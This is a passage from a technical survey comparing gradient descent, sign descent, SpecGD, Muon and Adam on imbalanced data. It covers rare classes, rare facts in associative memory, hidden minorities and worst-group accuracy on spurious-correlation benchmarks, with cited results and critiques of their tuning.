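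SpecGD learns common and rare classes more evenly than gradient descent. When gradient descent has raised the most common class's component to 0.62, the rarest class's component is at 0.33 and its loss is 0.27. When SpecGD has raised the most common class's component to 0.62, the rarest class's component is also at 0.62 and its loss is 0.15.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove two theorems about this advantage for infinitely small steps. Time $t$ is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, $k$ is the number of classes, $p_m$ and $p_M$ are the smallest and largest class shares, and $\text{SNR} = \mu^2/\sigma^2$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Until SpecGD has fitted the rarest class, its loss is lower by at least the following amounts:

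| SpecGD compared with | Conditions | Gap on the rarest class | Gap in class-balanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\mu \ge 1$, $k \ge 3\mu$, $p_m \le \frac{1}{5\,\text{SNR}+6k}$ | $\mu t/4$ | $\mu t/2$ |
| Normalized gradient descent | $p_m \le \frac{1}{2\,\text{SNR}+4k}$, $k \ge \frac{9}{p_M-p_m}$ | $\mu t/2$ | $\mu t/2$ |

The three-class example does not meet these conditions. At an SNR of 8, the first theorem requires the rarest class to make up at most 1/58 of the data, and the second requires at most 1/28 and at least 30 classes. The rarest class in the example makes up 1/5. SpecGD still does better than gradient descent there, but not always by the stated amount. At step 62, the gap between them on the rarest class is 0.26, above the formula's 0.15, while the gap in class-balanced loss is 0.20, below the formula's 0.31.

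The theorems cover only the early part of training with squared loss. With cross-entropy and a limited number of examples, the methods can end at different solutions, because each approaches the classifier with the largest margin under its own norm. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this with 100 examples from 20 classes, with class $c$'s share proportional to $1/c$. Stopping SpecGD early gave the best worst-class test accuracy, which neither normalized gradient descent nor sign descent matched at any stopping point.

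### How depth changes the balance

Adding layers makes SpecGD learn classes at more similar rates, but can make gradient descent learn them at less similar rates. In a product of $L$ weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them and all weights starting close to zero, SpecGD raises each class's component by $\eta$ per step in every layer. The product of the $L$ values has to reach $a_c^*$, so each layer stops at $(a_c^*)^{1/L}$. Taking the root brings the ratios between classes closer to 1, so the classes need more similar numbers of steps.

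| Layers | Steps for the 50% class | Steps for the 30% class | Steps for the 20% class | Slowest relative to fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 71 | 62 | 30% longer |
| 2 | 89 | 84 | 78 | 14% longer |
| 4 | 95 | 92 | 89 | 7% longer |

When gradient descent trains a two-layer model, the time to learn a class is roughly proportional to $1/p_c$, so the 20% class takes about 2.5 times as long as the 50% class. The ratio is only 1.9 in the one-layer model because the noise term $\sigma^2$ speeds up learning equally for all classes, which reduces the effect of the imbalance.

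The delay comes from the small starting weights. Each layer's gradient has the other layer's weights as a factor, so it is tiny at first, and the loss plateaus until the strongest component has grown. It then plateaus again before the next component grows. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, find that Muon avoids these plateaus when it is used to factor a target matrix into two others. Muon learns the strongest components at the same rate and finishes the weaker ones first.

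A model that takes equal steps for different patterns does not always learn them equally. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) analyzes data in which fine classes belong to a few coarse categories, and shows that Muon reduces the imbalance between the two levels in the learned representation compared with Adam, but does not eliminate it.

### Storing facts of different frequency

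A language model has to learn facts as well as words, and some facts are much rarer in its training text than others. A simple model for this is a linear associative memory, a matrix $W$ that turns a vector for a question, such as the capital of France, into a vector for the answer. If $e_j$ is the vector for question $j$ and $\tilde e_j$ the vector for its answer, the matrix can store $K$ facts as a sum:

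$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \tilde e_j\, e_j^\top$$

The gradient has the same form as an SVD when the question vectors are at right angles to each other and the answer vectors are too. Each fact is then a separate pattern, and its share of the data determines its strength in the gradient. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports angles close to 90 degrees for 3,000 facts in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

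They then analyze a single step from zero weights under cross-entropy. Suppose there are 10,000 facts, and the most common 20% account for 80% of the data. Each common fact is then 16 times as frequent as each rare one. After one step of gradient descent, the correct answer's logit leads the others by an amount proportional to the fact's frequency. If the step is large enough to give the correct answers to common facts a probability of 90%, their lead is 11.4. The lead for rare facts is only 0.71, which gives their correct answers a probability of about 0.02%, compared with 0.01% from guessing. Muon gives all facts nearly the same lead, so the correct answers to rare facts also reach almost 90%.

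Wang and colleagues prove that Muon's balance does not depend on which perpendicular vectors represent the facts. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, is as balanced as Muon if each fact has its own entries in the matrix, but with other vectors the worst-learned fact's probability can fall toward zero as the number of facts grows. This happens for the same reason that sign descent lost the weaker pattern in the two-by-two example.

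Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, extend the analysis to a full training run. After $t$ steps of size 1, the loss on a fact with frequency $p_j$ is, up to constant factors,

$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{1}{p_j t}, \qquad \text{Muon: } K e^{-t}$$

where the exponent for Muon is exact only in the limit of many facts. Muon therefore learns all facts together, as sign descent did with classes in Kunstner and colleagues' model, where each class had its own inputs. Li and colleagues show that sign descent can match Muon if it first rotates the gradient so that each fact has its own entry. No practical optimizer can do this, because the right rotation is unknown. In their simulations, normalized gradient descent was faster than gradient descent but still less balanced than Muon.

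Their results also cover wrong answers in the training data. If the frequency of the $i$-th group of facts is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$, the excess loss after $T$ steps satisfies

$$\text{gradient descent: at least of order } \frac{\log K}{T^{1-1/\beta}}, \qquad \text{Muon: at most of order } \left(\frac{\log K}{T}\right)^2$$

For $\beta = 2$, taking four times as many steps reduces the bound for gradient descent by a factor of 2 and the bound for Muon by a factor of 16. As with sign descent, the Muon bound requires a step size chosen for the planned length of training. The analysis leaves out momentum and assumes zero starting weights and at least as many dimensions as facts.

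Li and colleagues also trained language models with about 100 million parameters on different amounts of text. The loss fell faster with additional data under Muon than under SGD, as the theory predicts. The comparison did not include Adam, so it does not show whether the loss also falls faster under Muon than under Adam.

### Evidence on rare facts

Wang and colleagues tested Muon on rare facts using invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. How often each person appeared in the training data followed a power law. They trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions such as where a person worked. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. SGD did poorly on rare people, while Muon learned faster and more evenly than Adam.

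They also trained a model of the same size on web text for 10,000 steps to see which parts of a transformer benefit. Attention layers use query and key matrices to determine which earlier words matter, and value and output matrices to pass on information from them. Feed-forward layers then process each word separately. Earlier research had linked the value, output and feed-forward matrices to the storage of facts.

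| Matrices trained with Muon, with Adam for the rest | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Queries and keys | 3.893 |
| Values and outputs | 3.764 |
| Values, outputs and feed-forward layers | 3.586 |
| All of the above | 3.565 |

Using Muon on the value, output and feed-forward matrices achieved 94% of the total improvement. Muon helped much less on the query and key matrices, even though they have as many parameters as the value and output matrices. Muon also closed most of the gap between frequent and rare people on the biographies when it trained only the value, output and feed-forward matrices. This fits the associative-memory explanation, although the loss on web text does not separate rare facts from common ones.

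### Evidence on rare classes

Vasudeva and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on their version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 20. After one epoch, test accuracy on the rare classes was about 20% with Muon, compared with less than 10% with either normalized momentum descent or Signum. Accuracy on the common classes was similar for all three optimizers. The difference on the rare classes shrank later in training, but Muon stayed ahead.

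They repeated the experiment with imbalance ratios of 1, 5 and 10. At a ratio of 1, where the data is balanced, the methods performed about equally well. Muon's lead grew with the ratio, which is good evidence that imbalance causes the lead. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Muon was at least as good as the other methods at every ratio, but the ratio made less difference.

In these experiments, Vasudeva and colleagues chose each optimizer's settings by its accuracy on the rare classes, so the tuning used class information even though the optimizers did not. They also report using only one Newton–Schulz iteration per step. With PyTorch's default coefficients, one iteration would leave large differences between the update's singular values, so their Muon updates were probably less even than SpecGD's.

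Muon's advantage over Adam disappeared when the network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Adam then had the highest accuracy on the rare classes, followed by Muon and Signum, while normalized momentum descent learned them much later. A pretrained network already contains many useful features, so learning new ones quickly may matter less.

Switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning can also lower performance. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) found this when a whole network pretrained with Adam was fine-tuned with Muon, apparently because the updates disrupt what the network has learned. The drop was smaller with LoRA, which trains only small additional matrices. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the better optimizer for fine-tuning depends on the amount of pretraining data.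 Neither study tests rare classes, so they offer only possible explanations for the CIFAR-10 result.

Muon does not always beat Adam in training from scratch. Muon, Shampoo and Adam all learned the rare classes on Kunstner and colleagues' barcoded version of MNIST. Li and colleagues found that Muon was more accurate than AdamW on the rarest groups of an imbalanced version of MNIST, but they used a step size of 0.005 for every optimizer. A good step size for one optimizer can be poor for another, so this is weak evidence for a difference between Muon and AdamW.

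Muon may tolerate imbalance better than Adam because imbalance increases the loss's curvature less under Muon, and high curvature limits the step size. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) measured a normalized form of this curvature during training on artificial data. Between the lowest and highest levels of imbalance, it rose from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon.

### Evidence on rare words and skills

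To study rare words, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a transformer on 500 short children's stories from the TinyStories collection, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They counted the less frequent half of the vocabulary as rare and the top fifth as frequent. On held-out stories, Muon improved faster than SGD and Adam on both groups. On the training stories, the gap between the two groups was smaller with Muon than with the other optimizers. The held-out set contained only 50 stories, and the model was tiny by current standards.

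In another experiment, the rare pattern was a skill. The training sequences were 90% stories and 10% arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle showed two examples of adding the same hidden number and asked for the answer to a third. Muon learned the two tasks at more similar speeds than SGD did and was better at the puzzles, but Adam performed about as well as Muon.

*On How Muon Reshapes Skill Learning Dynamics* studies a more controlled setting, in which a network learns several parity tasks that occur at different frequencies. In a parity task, the network must determine whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions is odd or even. The network learned these tasks more in parallel with Muon than with other optimizers. In a simple model that infers a linear rule from examples in its input, Muon converged at the same speed regardless of how imbalanced the tasks or inputs were.

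Because Muon learns patterns in parallel, it also changes the order in which a network learns general and specific knowledge. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer linear model to match 13 attributes, such as needing oxygen, with 12 plants and animals. Gradient descent separated plants from animals by step 20, well before it learned finer categories such as mammals. Muon learned all the levels at similar rates. Both optimizers had learned the whole task by step 120.

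### What equal learning rates can cost

Gradient descent tends to learn the strongest patterns first, which can help a network generalize. Dragutinović and colleagues call this tendency a simplicity bias, because the network starts with a simple solution and adds complexity only as training continues. SpecGD lacks this bias because it learns all the patterns at once.

They demonstrate the drawback with a network that has seven input formats and seven output formats, all sharing one hidden layer. Each input format represents the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, but each number always has the same target vector. Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output format, so the network can handle the rest only if it learns to treat the task as the same in every format.

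The networks trained with SGD and SpecGD both fit the training combinations perfectly. The SGD network also answered the 35 new combinations correctly, and its hidden layer used about four directions, one for each number. The SpecGD network used many more directions and failed on new combinations because it had memorized each training combination separately.

Learning weak patterns as fast as strong ones therefore helps when the weak patterns represent rare classes or rare facts. But when they are details of individual training combinations, learning them early can keep the network from finding the pattern that the combinations share. A weak pattern can also be a spurious feature, which SpecGD cannot distinguish from a rare core feature.

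## How long does each optimizer ignore a minority that nobody has labeled?

The theories of Adam and Muon described so far mostly give each rare class, word or fact its own direction in the data. A hidden minority may have no such direction, and nobody may know which examples belong to it. Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, cover this case by splitting the training loss into two parts:

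$$L(\theta) = L_1(\theta) + L_0(\theta)$$

Here $L_1$ is the majority's contribution to the average loss and $L_0$ is the minority's. An optimizer uses only the gradient of their sum, so it can run without group labels.

With small steps, gradient descent lowers the majority's loss as long as the angle between the total gradient $\nabla L$ and the majority's gradient $\nabla L_1$ is less than 90 degrees. Early in training, the majority's gradient is usually much longer than the minority's and largely determines the direction of the total, so the majority's loss falls whichever way the minority's gradient points. Bachoc and colleagues use the term "majority-adverse zone" for the region where the majority's loss rises. The total loss still falls there, so the minority's loss must fall by more than the majority's rises.

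A model with one parameter shows how this works. Suppose the best value of $\theta$ is 1 for 95% of the examples and −1 for the other 5%:

$$L_1(\theta) = 0.95 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2, \qquad L_0(\theta) = 0.05 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta+1)^2$$

The total loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.9$, close to the majority's own best value of 1. Starting from 3, gradient descent lowers both losses until $\theta$ reaches 1, then lowers the minority's loss while raising the majority's as $\theta$ moves from 1 to 0.9. Starting from 0, it lowers the majority's loss all the way to 0.9 and never enters the majority-adverse zone, while the minority's loss rises from 0.025 to 0.090.

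The minority's loss also rises early in training in real networks. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) calls this the "minority initial drop" and traces it to the angle between the two groups' gradients. The minority's loss rises when the cosine of that angle is below $-\|\nabla L_0\|/\|\nabla L_1\|$, where $L_0$ is the minority's loss and $L_1$ is the majority's. If the majority's gradient is 19 times as long, the minority's loss rises at any angle above about 93 degrees. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), training accuracy on the minority class fell to 0% before it recovered. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the loss on rare digits rise early under ERM, but with class weights the losses on rare and common digits fell together.

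### The minority-aware zone

Class weights are no help if the minority is hidden within the classes. One can try to infer the groups, or hope that a different optimizer reaches the minority sooner. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, study the second option. They assume only a limit on the minority's gradient:

$$\|\nabla L_0(\theta)\| \le \psi\,(\|\theta\| + D)$$

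The constant $D$ keeps the limit above zero when $\theta = 0$. The amplitude $\psi$ is roughly the minority's share of the data multiplied by how quickly its examples' gradients change with the parameters. A minority that makes up 1% of the data therefore has about a tenth of the amplitude of a similar minority at 10%. Every loss function that stays within the limit counts as an admissible minority.

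Suppose an optimizer moves the parameters in the direction $-v$. The majority's loss rises if $\langle v, \nabla L\rangle - \langle v, \nabla L_0\rangle$ is negative. Lezane and colleagues prove that, at any given point, $\nabla L_0$ can be any vector within the limit. The majority's loss rises most if that vector has the maximum length and points along $v$. Some admissible minority therefore gains at the majority's expense exactly when

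$$\frac{\langle v, \nabla L(\theta)\rangle}{\|v\|} < \psi\,(\|\theta\| + D)$$

The points that satisfy this condition form the minority-aware zone, and the entry time is when training first reaches it. Before then, every step favors the majority, no matter which admissible way the loss is split.

The left side measures how fast the total loss falls per unit of distance. For gradient descent it is $\|\nabla L\|$. For sign descent it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries divided by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of nonzero entries. For SpecGD it is the sum of the gradient's singular values divided by $\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values (the gradient's rank).

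Gradient descent has the smallest zone because it follows the steepest direction. For a gradient with entries 10 and 1, the left side is 10.05 for gradient descent and 7.78 for sign descent. If the right side is 8, only sign descent is in its zone. Being in the zone does not necessarily help the real minority, because a step that follows the total gradient less closely can more easily raise the majority's loss.

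### Upper bounds on the entry time

The bounds follow from how fast the loss must fall outside the zone. There, $\|\nabla L\|$ is at least $\psi D$ for gradient descent, so the loss falls at a rate of at least $\psi^2D^2$. The loss can fall by at most $\Delta = L(\theta_{\text{init}}) - L_\star$, its starting value minus its lowest possible value, so gradient descent must enter the zone by time $\Delta/(\psi^2D^2)$. Sign descent lowers the loss at a rate of at least $\psi D\sqrt{k}$, and SpecGD at least $\psi D\sqrt{r}$.

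Lezane and colleagues also analyze Newton descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. The length of the gradient then shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}$. Newton descent serves only as a reference because it is impractical for large networks and the analysis requires the loss to curve upward in every direction.

| Method | Upper bound on entry time | Effect of a tenfold smaller $\psi$ on the bound |
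|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\Delta/(\psi^2D^2)$ | 100 times as long |
| Sign descent | $\Delta/(\psi D\bar M)$ | 10 times as long |
| SpecGD | $\Delta/(\psi D\bar R)$ | 10 times as long |
| Newton descent | $\log\left(\lVert\nabla L(\theta_{\text{init}})\rVert/(\psi D)\right)$ | 2.3 units longer |

Here $\bar M$ and $\bar R$ are the averages of $\sqrt{k}$ and $\sqrt{r}$ before entry. If a million gradient entries are nonzero throughout, $\bar M$ is 1,000. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, $\bar R$ is at most about 32. These factors reflect the length of the steps. Sign descent, for example, changes each of the $k$ parameters by the full step size $\eta$, so its step has length $\eta\sqrt{k}$. A sparse or low-rank gradient reduces the benefit of these longer steps.

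The theorem behind the table also gives normalized gradient descent a bound of $\Delta/(\psi D)$, so the change from $1/\psi^2$ to $1/\psi$ does not require the sign or the singular value decomposition. Capping the length of the gradient, rather than normalizing it, leaves the bound at order $1/\psi^2$ once $\psi$ is small. A shorter entry time is not evidence of more balanced learning, because normalized gradient descent follows the same path as gradient descent and enters the same zone at the same point, with the same losses for both groups.

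### Why the bounds do not rank the optimizers

Lezane and colleagues recommend methods such as AdamW and Muon for imbalanced data without group labels, partly because of these bounds. They also acknowledge that comparing upper bounds does not establish which method enters first on a given problem. The loss $L(\theta) = \theta^2/2$ shows how far the bounds can be from the actual times. With $D = 1$ and a start at $\theta = 1$, these are:

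| $\psi$ | Gradient descent, bound | Gradient descent, actual | Sign descent, bound | Sign descent, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 2.2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 6.9 | 500 | 1.00 |

Sign descent enters first here, but making $\psi$ a hundred times smaller only triples the time for gradient descent. Starting from $\theta = 100$ reverses the order. With $\psi = 0.1$, gradient descent enters at time 6.8 and sign descent at 99.9, because gradient descent moves quickly while the gradient is large. Lezane and colleagues derive tighter bounds under an extra assumption about the loss's growth, but even these give the wrong order, 1,252 for gradient descent and 1,000 for sign descent.

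They do prove a direct comparison for strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. As $\psi$ approaches zero, the entry time of gradient descent grows without limit, while that of sign descent stays bounded. How small $\psi$ must be for gradient descent to be slower depends on the problem. In the example that starts at 100, it must be below about $4 \times 10^{-42}$. They also construct losses on which gradient descent, sign descent and SpecGD take as long as their bounds allow, up to constant factors, but the worst case is different for each method.

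The order of the optimizers can also reverse depending on the data, as Kunstner and Bach found for large vocabularies whose word frequencies fall off faster than under Zipf's law.

These bounds are also hard to translate into training steps because they measure time as the step size multiplied by the number of steps. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Lezane and colleagues, the step size was 0.001 for AdamW and 0.05 for SGD, so one unit of time corresponds to 1,000 steps of AdamW but only 20 of SGD. They argue that practical step sizes lie in a limited range, but in the published settings they list, the largest is about 20 times the smallest for image classification and about 700 times for language models. An optimizer with a shorter entry time can therefore easily need as many steps as another optimizer, or more.

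Training can also enter the minority-aware zone without benefiting the real minority. In the 95/5 example, the minority satisfies the limit with $\psi = 0.05$ and $D = 1$. The run that starts at 0 enters the minority-aware zone at about $\theta = 0.81$, where some other admissible minority would benefit, but the real minority's loss keeps rising until training ends at 0.9. The real minority's majority-adverse zone lies inside the minority-aware zone, so training can never enter the majority-adverse zone first. An upper bound on the time to enter the minority-aware zone therefore doesn't limit how long it takes for the real minority to benefit.

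Sign descent and SpecGD have bounds of the same order in $\psi$, but they can treat a rare task very differently. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) simulates two tasks that make up 95% and 5% of the data, with one example per step. The tasks overlap in such a way that every sign descent step on the common task lowers the margin on the rare one. After 3,000 steps, the median margins were:

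| Method | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 40.28 | 2.15 |
| Sign descent | 38.40 | −12.35 |

The negative margin means that sign descent got the rare task wrong. Muon got it right, but its margins on the two tasks differed by a factor of 19, as did the tasks' frequencies. With one example per step, each Muon update affected only the task it came from, so the common task received 19 times as many updates. Muon can balance two patterns within a gradient only if both appear in the same batch or in the momentum.

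### Measured entry times in linear regression

Lezane and colleagues measured entry times in linear regression, where they could calculate $\psi$. They predicted the temperature at which each of 21,000 materials becomes superconducting (the Superconductor dataset) and the release year of each of 513,000 songs (YearPredictionMSD). To vary the dimension $d$, they kept different numbers of principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. The minority was the 3 to 20 examples with the most extreme features.

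Gradient descent and sign descent used the same step size. If all gradient entries are nonzero, the ratio of their bounds is proportional to $\sqrt{d}/\psi$. The measured ratios of gradient descent's entry time to sign descent's scaled as follows:

| | Scaling of the ratio | Effect of a tenfold smaller $\psi$ | Effect of a fourfold larger $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the bounds | $d^{0.5}/\psi$ | × 10 | × 2 |
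| Superconductor | $d^{0.65}/\psi^{0.90}$ | × 7.9 | × 2.5 |
| YearPredictionMSD | $d^{0.51}/\psi^{0.37}$ | × 2.3 | × 2.0 |

The effect of dimension was close to the prediction on both datasets, but the effect of $\psi$ was much weaker than predicted on YearPredictionMSD. Across nine combinations of $D$ and step size, the exponent of $1/\psi$ ranged from 0.24 to 0.39 on that dataset and from 0.68 to 0.91 on Superconductor. Sign descent's relative advantage therefore grew as the minority became weaker, but how fast it grew depended strongly on the dataset. The experiment measured entry into the minority-aware zone and did not measure whether the loss on the chosen examples fell.

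### Accuracy on hidden and rare groups

For neural networks, $\psi$ and the entry time are too hard to calculate, so Lezane and colleagues compared accuracy instead. Their Covertype task uses 54 map variables, such as elevation, to distinguish lodgepole pine from all other forest types. The two labels are about equally common, but the second contains a hidden minority, aspen, which makes up 1.6% of the data. For CIFAR-10 they followed Bachoc and colleagues, who made cars the minority by removing most of the car images.

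They switched off momentum in all the optimizers and also the running average of squared gradients in AdamW, which makes AdamW almost the same as sign descent. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over training for Covertype and over the first 30 iterations for CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Group | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | Aspen | 51.40 | 63.93 | not tested |
| | Rest of the data | 88.25 | 90.99 | not tested |
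| CIFAR-10 | Cars | 86.04 | 91.82 | 96.48 |
| | Rest of the data | 92.92 | 95.45 | 98.39 |

On Covertype, AdamW's accuracy was higher than SGD's by 12.5 percentage points on the minority class, aspen, and by 2.7 points on the majority. But the minority also had more errors to correct, and the proportional reductions were similar. AdamW made 26% fewer errors than SGD on aspen and 23% fewer on the rest. On CIFAR-10, Muon made 75% fewer errors on cars and 77% fewer on the other classes. An optimizer that learned everything faster could produce the same pattern. Comparing minority accuracy when each optimizer reaches the same majority accuracy would show whether an optimizer helps the minority in particular or only learns faster. The CIFAR-10 gap is also temporary, since accuracy on both groups reached 99% after iteration 40.

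The optimizers differed most in language modeling. Lezane and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and treated the rarest 5% of tokens as the minority. The loss on the majority fell steadily with all three optimizers. The loss on rare tokens rose at first with AdamW and Muon and then fell, while with SGD it rose throughout the 2,000 steps. By the end, the Muon model had a lower loss on rare tokens than a fully pretrained model of the same design, but a higher loss on the majority.

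Part of SGD's failure may come from its settings. Lezane and colleagues list one step size for each optimizer. For SGD it was 0.02, although their survey of published settings includes about 0.1 for a similar model. They also used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about the batch size at which Srećković and colleagues saw SGD struggle with rare words.

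## How much does changing only the optimizer help the worst group?

In several studies that kept the ordinary loss and changed only the optimizer, Adam and Muon usually beat SGD on worst-group accuracy. Adam's lead on the standard benchmarks ranges from half a point to 26 points, but SGD does better in some settings. The studies compared accuracy across groups because an optimizer that learns rare words or classes sooner may not be more accurate on a minority group whose examples contradict a spurious feature.

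### Color as the dominant pattern

Vasudeva and colleagues used a version of Colored-MNIST in which color matches the label 99% of the time. They computed the directions in which the training images vary most and found that the strongest ones correspond to color. Digit shape appears only in weaker directions. Gradient descent should therefore learn color well before shape, while SpecGD and Muon should learn both at similar rates.

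The experiment used a small fully connected network, trained for 500 epochs with the whole dataset at every step. Normalized momentum descent, Signum and Muon all classified images with the usual color almost perfectly. On images with the opposite color, Muon was more accurate than the other two, especially early in training. SpecGD had the same advantage over normalized gradient descent and sign descent.

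Shampoo does not fit this explanation as well. Its simplified form is also SpecGD, but Shampoo and Adam did not clearly differ on the minority groups. Equal steps along all patterns may explain Muon's lead over Signum but not predict how every practical optimizer will rank.

### Why Adam can learn richer features than SGD

Adam adjusts each parameter separately, so its effect on features has to be explained on its own. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyze a network with one hidden layer that classifies points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary makes fewer errors.

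Each hidden unit has a weight vector $w$ and outputs $w \cdot x$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. In one of the paper's simulations, the cluster centers are at $(-0.375, 0)$ and $(0.225, \pm 0.3)$, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. A unit that counts toward the right-hand class and whose weight vector points 30 degrees above the horizontal is active for nearly all points in the upper right cluster and about two thirds of those in the lower right cluster. These two clusters pull the unit's weights in opposite vertical directions, so most of the vertical pull cancels out.

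The resulting gradient step points only 16 degrees above the horizontal. Gradient descent follows this direction, and the unit gradually turns toward the horizontal. Sign descent moves equally far in both coordinates, at 45 degrees, so the unit keeps a substantial vertical component.

In the limit, gradient descent uses only the horizontal coordinate, while sign descent uses both:

$$\text{gradient descent: } \hat y = \text{sign}(x_1), \qquad \text{sign descent: } \hat y = \text{sign}(3x_1 + |x_2|)$$

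Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues prove that the second rule has lower test error if the clusters are far enough apart. Their analysis of training assumes unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a linear loss. In simulations with limited data, cross-entropy and Adam itself, Adam also learned a bent boundary, but its test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher.

The difference was much larger in an image task with a spurious feature. The network had to distinguish the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. In training, every 0 had a small red patch in the corner and every 1 or 2 had a green one, so both the digit and the patch predicted the label. With the colors swapped at test time, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. The SGD network gave the same answer as a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

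In another experiment, Adam reached higher test accuracy than SGD at a comparable training loss, so its advantage was not only speed. Each example had 50 inputs with values of 1 or −1. A complicated function of eight inputs determined the label, and one other input matched the label 90% of the time. Test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. Both networks learned the spurious input early, but the Adam network relied on it less as training continued. With another common way of choosing the starting weights, the gap was smaller (95.6% with SGD and 97.3% with Adam).

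### Better features can still give wrong predictions

The Dominoes dataset separates what a network has learned from how it uses that knowledge. Each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determines the label, while the digit agrees with it in 95% or 99% of the training images. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on the original test images, on images with the digit blacked out, and after retraining the last layer on group-balanced validation data. The results, in percent, were:

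| Network and digit–label agreement | Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | Original images | 0.81 | 14.17 |
| | Digit blacked out | 1.66 | 20.63 |
| | Retrained last layer | 71.04 | 84.66 |
| ResNet-34, 95% | Original images | 0.24 | 9.60 |
| | Digit blacked out | 0.00 | 18.31 |
| | Retrained last layer | 59.25 | 82.68 |
| ResNet-34, 99% | Original images | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| | Digit blacked out | 0.00 | 3.32 |
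| | Retrained last layer | 47.60 | 69.11 |

Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so a score of 14% means the Adam network still usually follows the digit when digit and vehicle disagree. Retraining the last layer shows that the network had learned much more about vehicles than its predictions suggested. At 99% agreement, Adam had no advantage on the original images but led by more than 21 points after retraining. Adam therefore learned better features for the task, but using them required examples with group labels.

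These runs used batches of 32 images and one initial step size per optimizer, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues tried several settings in their Muon study and used batches of 2,048. Muon did better than SGD throughout training, both before and after retraining the last layer. It improved faster than Adam at first, but the two ended at a similar level. Muon, Shampoo and Adam all had much higher accuracy than SGD after retraining.

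### Results on the standard benchmarks

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks on four standard datasets. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the spread across four runs for the worst group:

| Dataset | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.95 ± 0.94 | 73.44 ± 2.57 | 85.74 | 86.33 |
| CelebA | 67.64 ± 3.09 | 68.19 ± 2.66 | 93.73 | 94.10 |
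| MultiNLI | 54.38 ± 1.59 | 67.21 ± 1.93 | 80.17 | 81.78 |
| CivilComments | 43.72 ± 4.22 | 69.64 ± 2.18 | 72.99 | 83.71 |

(The paper describes the averages as group-balanced. On CelebA this cannot be right, because if one of four groups is at 67.64%, their unweighted mean is at most 91.9%.)

The paper describes Adam's worst-group accuracy as significantly better than SGD's on all four datasets, but on the two image datasets the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD was also almost 11 points behind on average accuracy, so it may have trained the network poorly overall. The clearest evidence that Adam helps the worst group specifically comes from MultiNLI, where it gained 13 points on that group and less than 2 points on average.

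The tuning favored Adam. On the image datasets, the researchers used one published setting for SGD but tried four combinations of step size and weight decay for Adam. On the text datasets, they fixed SGD's step size but varied Adam's. More thorough tuning might have changed the results considerably. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings for ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA and reached scores more than 11 points above Adam's here.

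Muon also beat SGD on the worst group in CelebA and MultiNLI, while average accuracy was similar for all the optimizers. Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, and searched extensively over step size, momentum and weight decay. Muon did about as well as Adam on CelebA after enough epochs and slightly worse on MultiNLI. Similarly, in their CIFAR-10 experiments, Muon lost its lead over Adam on rare classes when training started from pretrained weights.

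The Muon experiments used large batches, 1,024 images for CelebA and 512 sentence pairs for MultiNLI, because earlier studies had found a larger gap between SGD and adaptive optimizers with large batches. Muon's advantage over SGD may therefore be smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. However, large batches cannot explain all the differences between optimizers, since Adam made large gains on text with batches of 32 in *The Rich and the Simple*.

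### RMSProp and demographic groups

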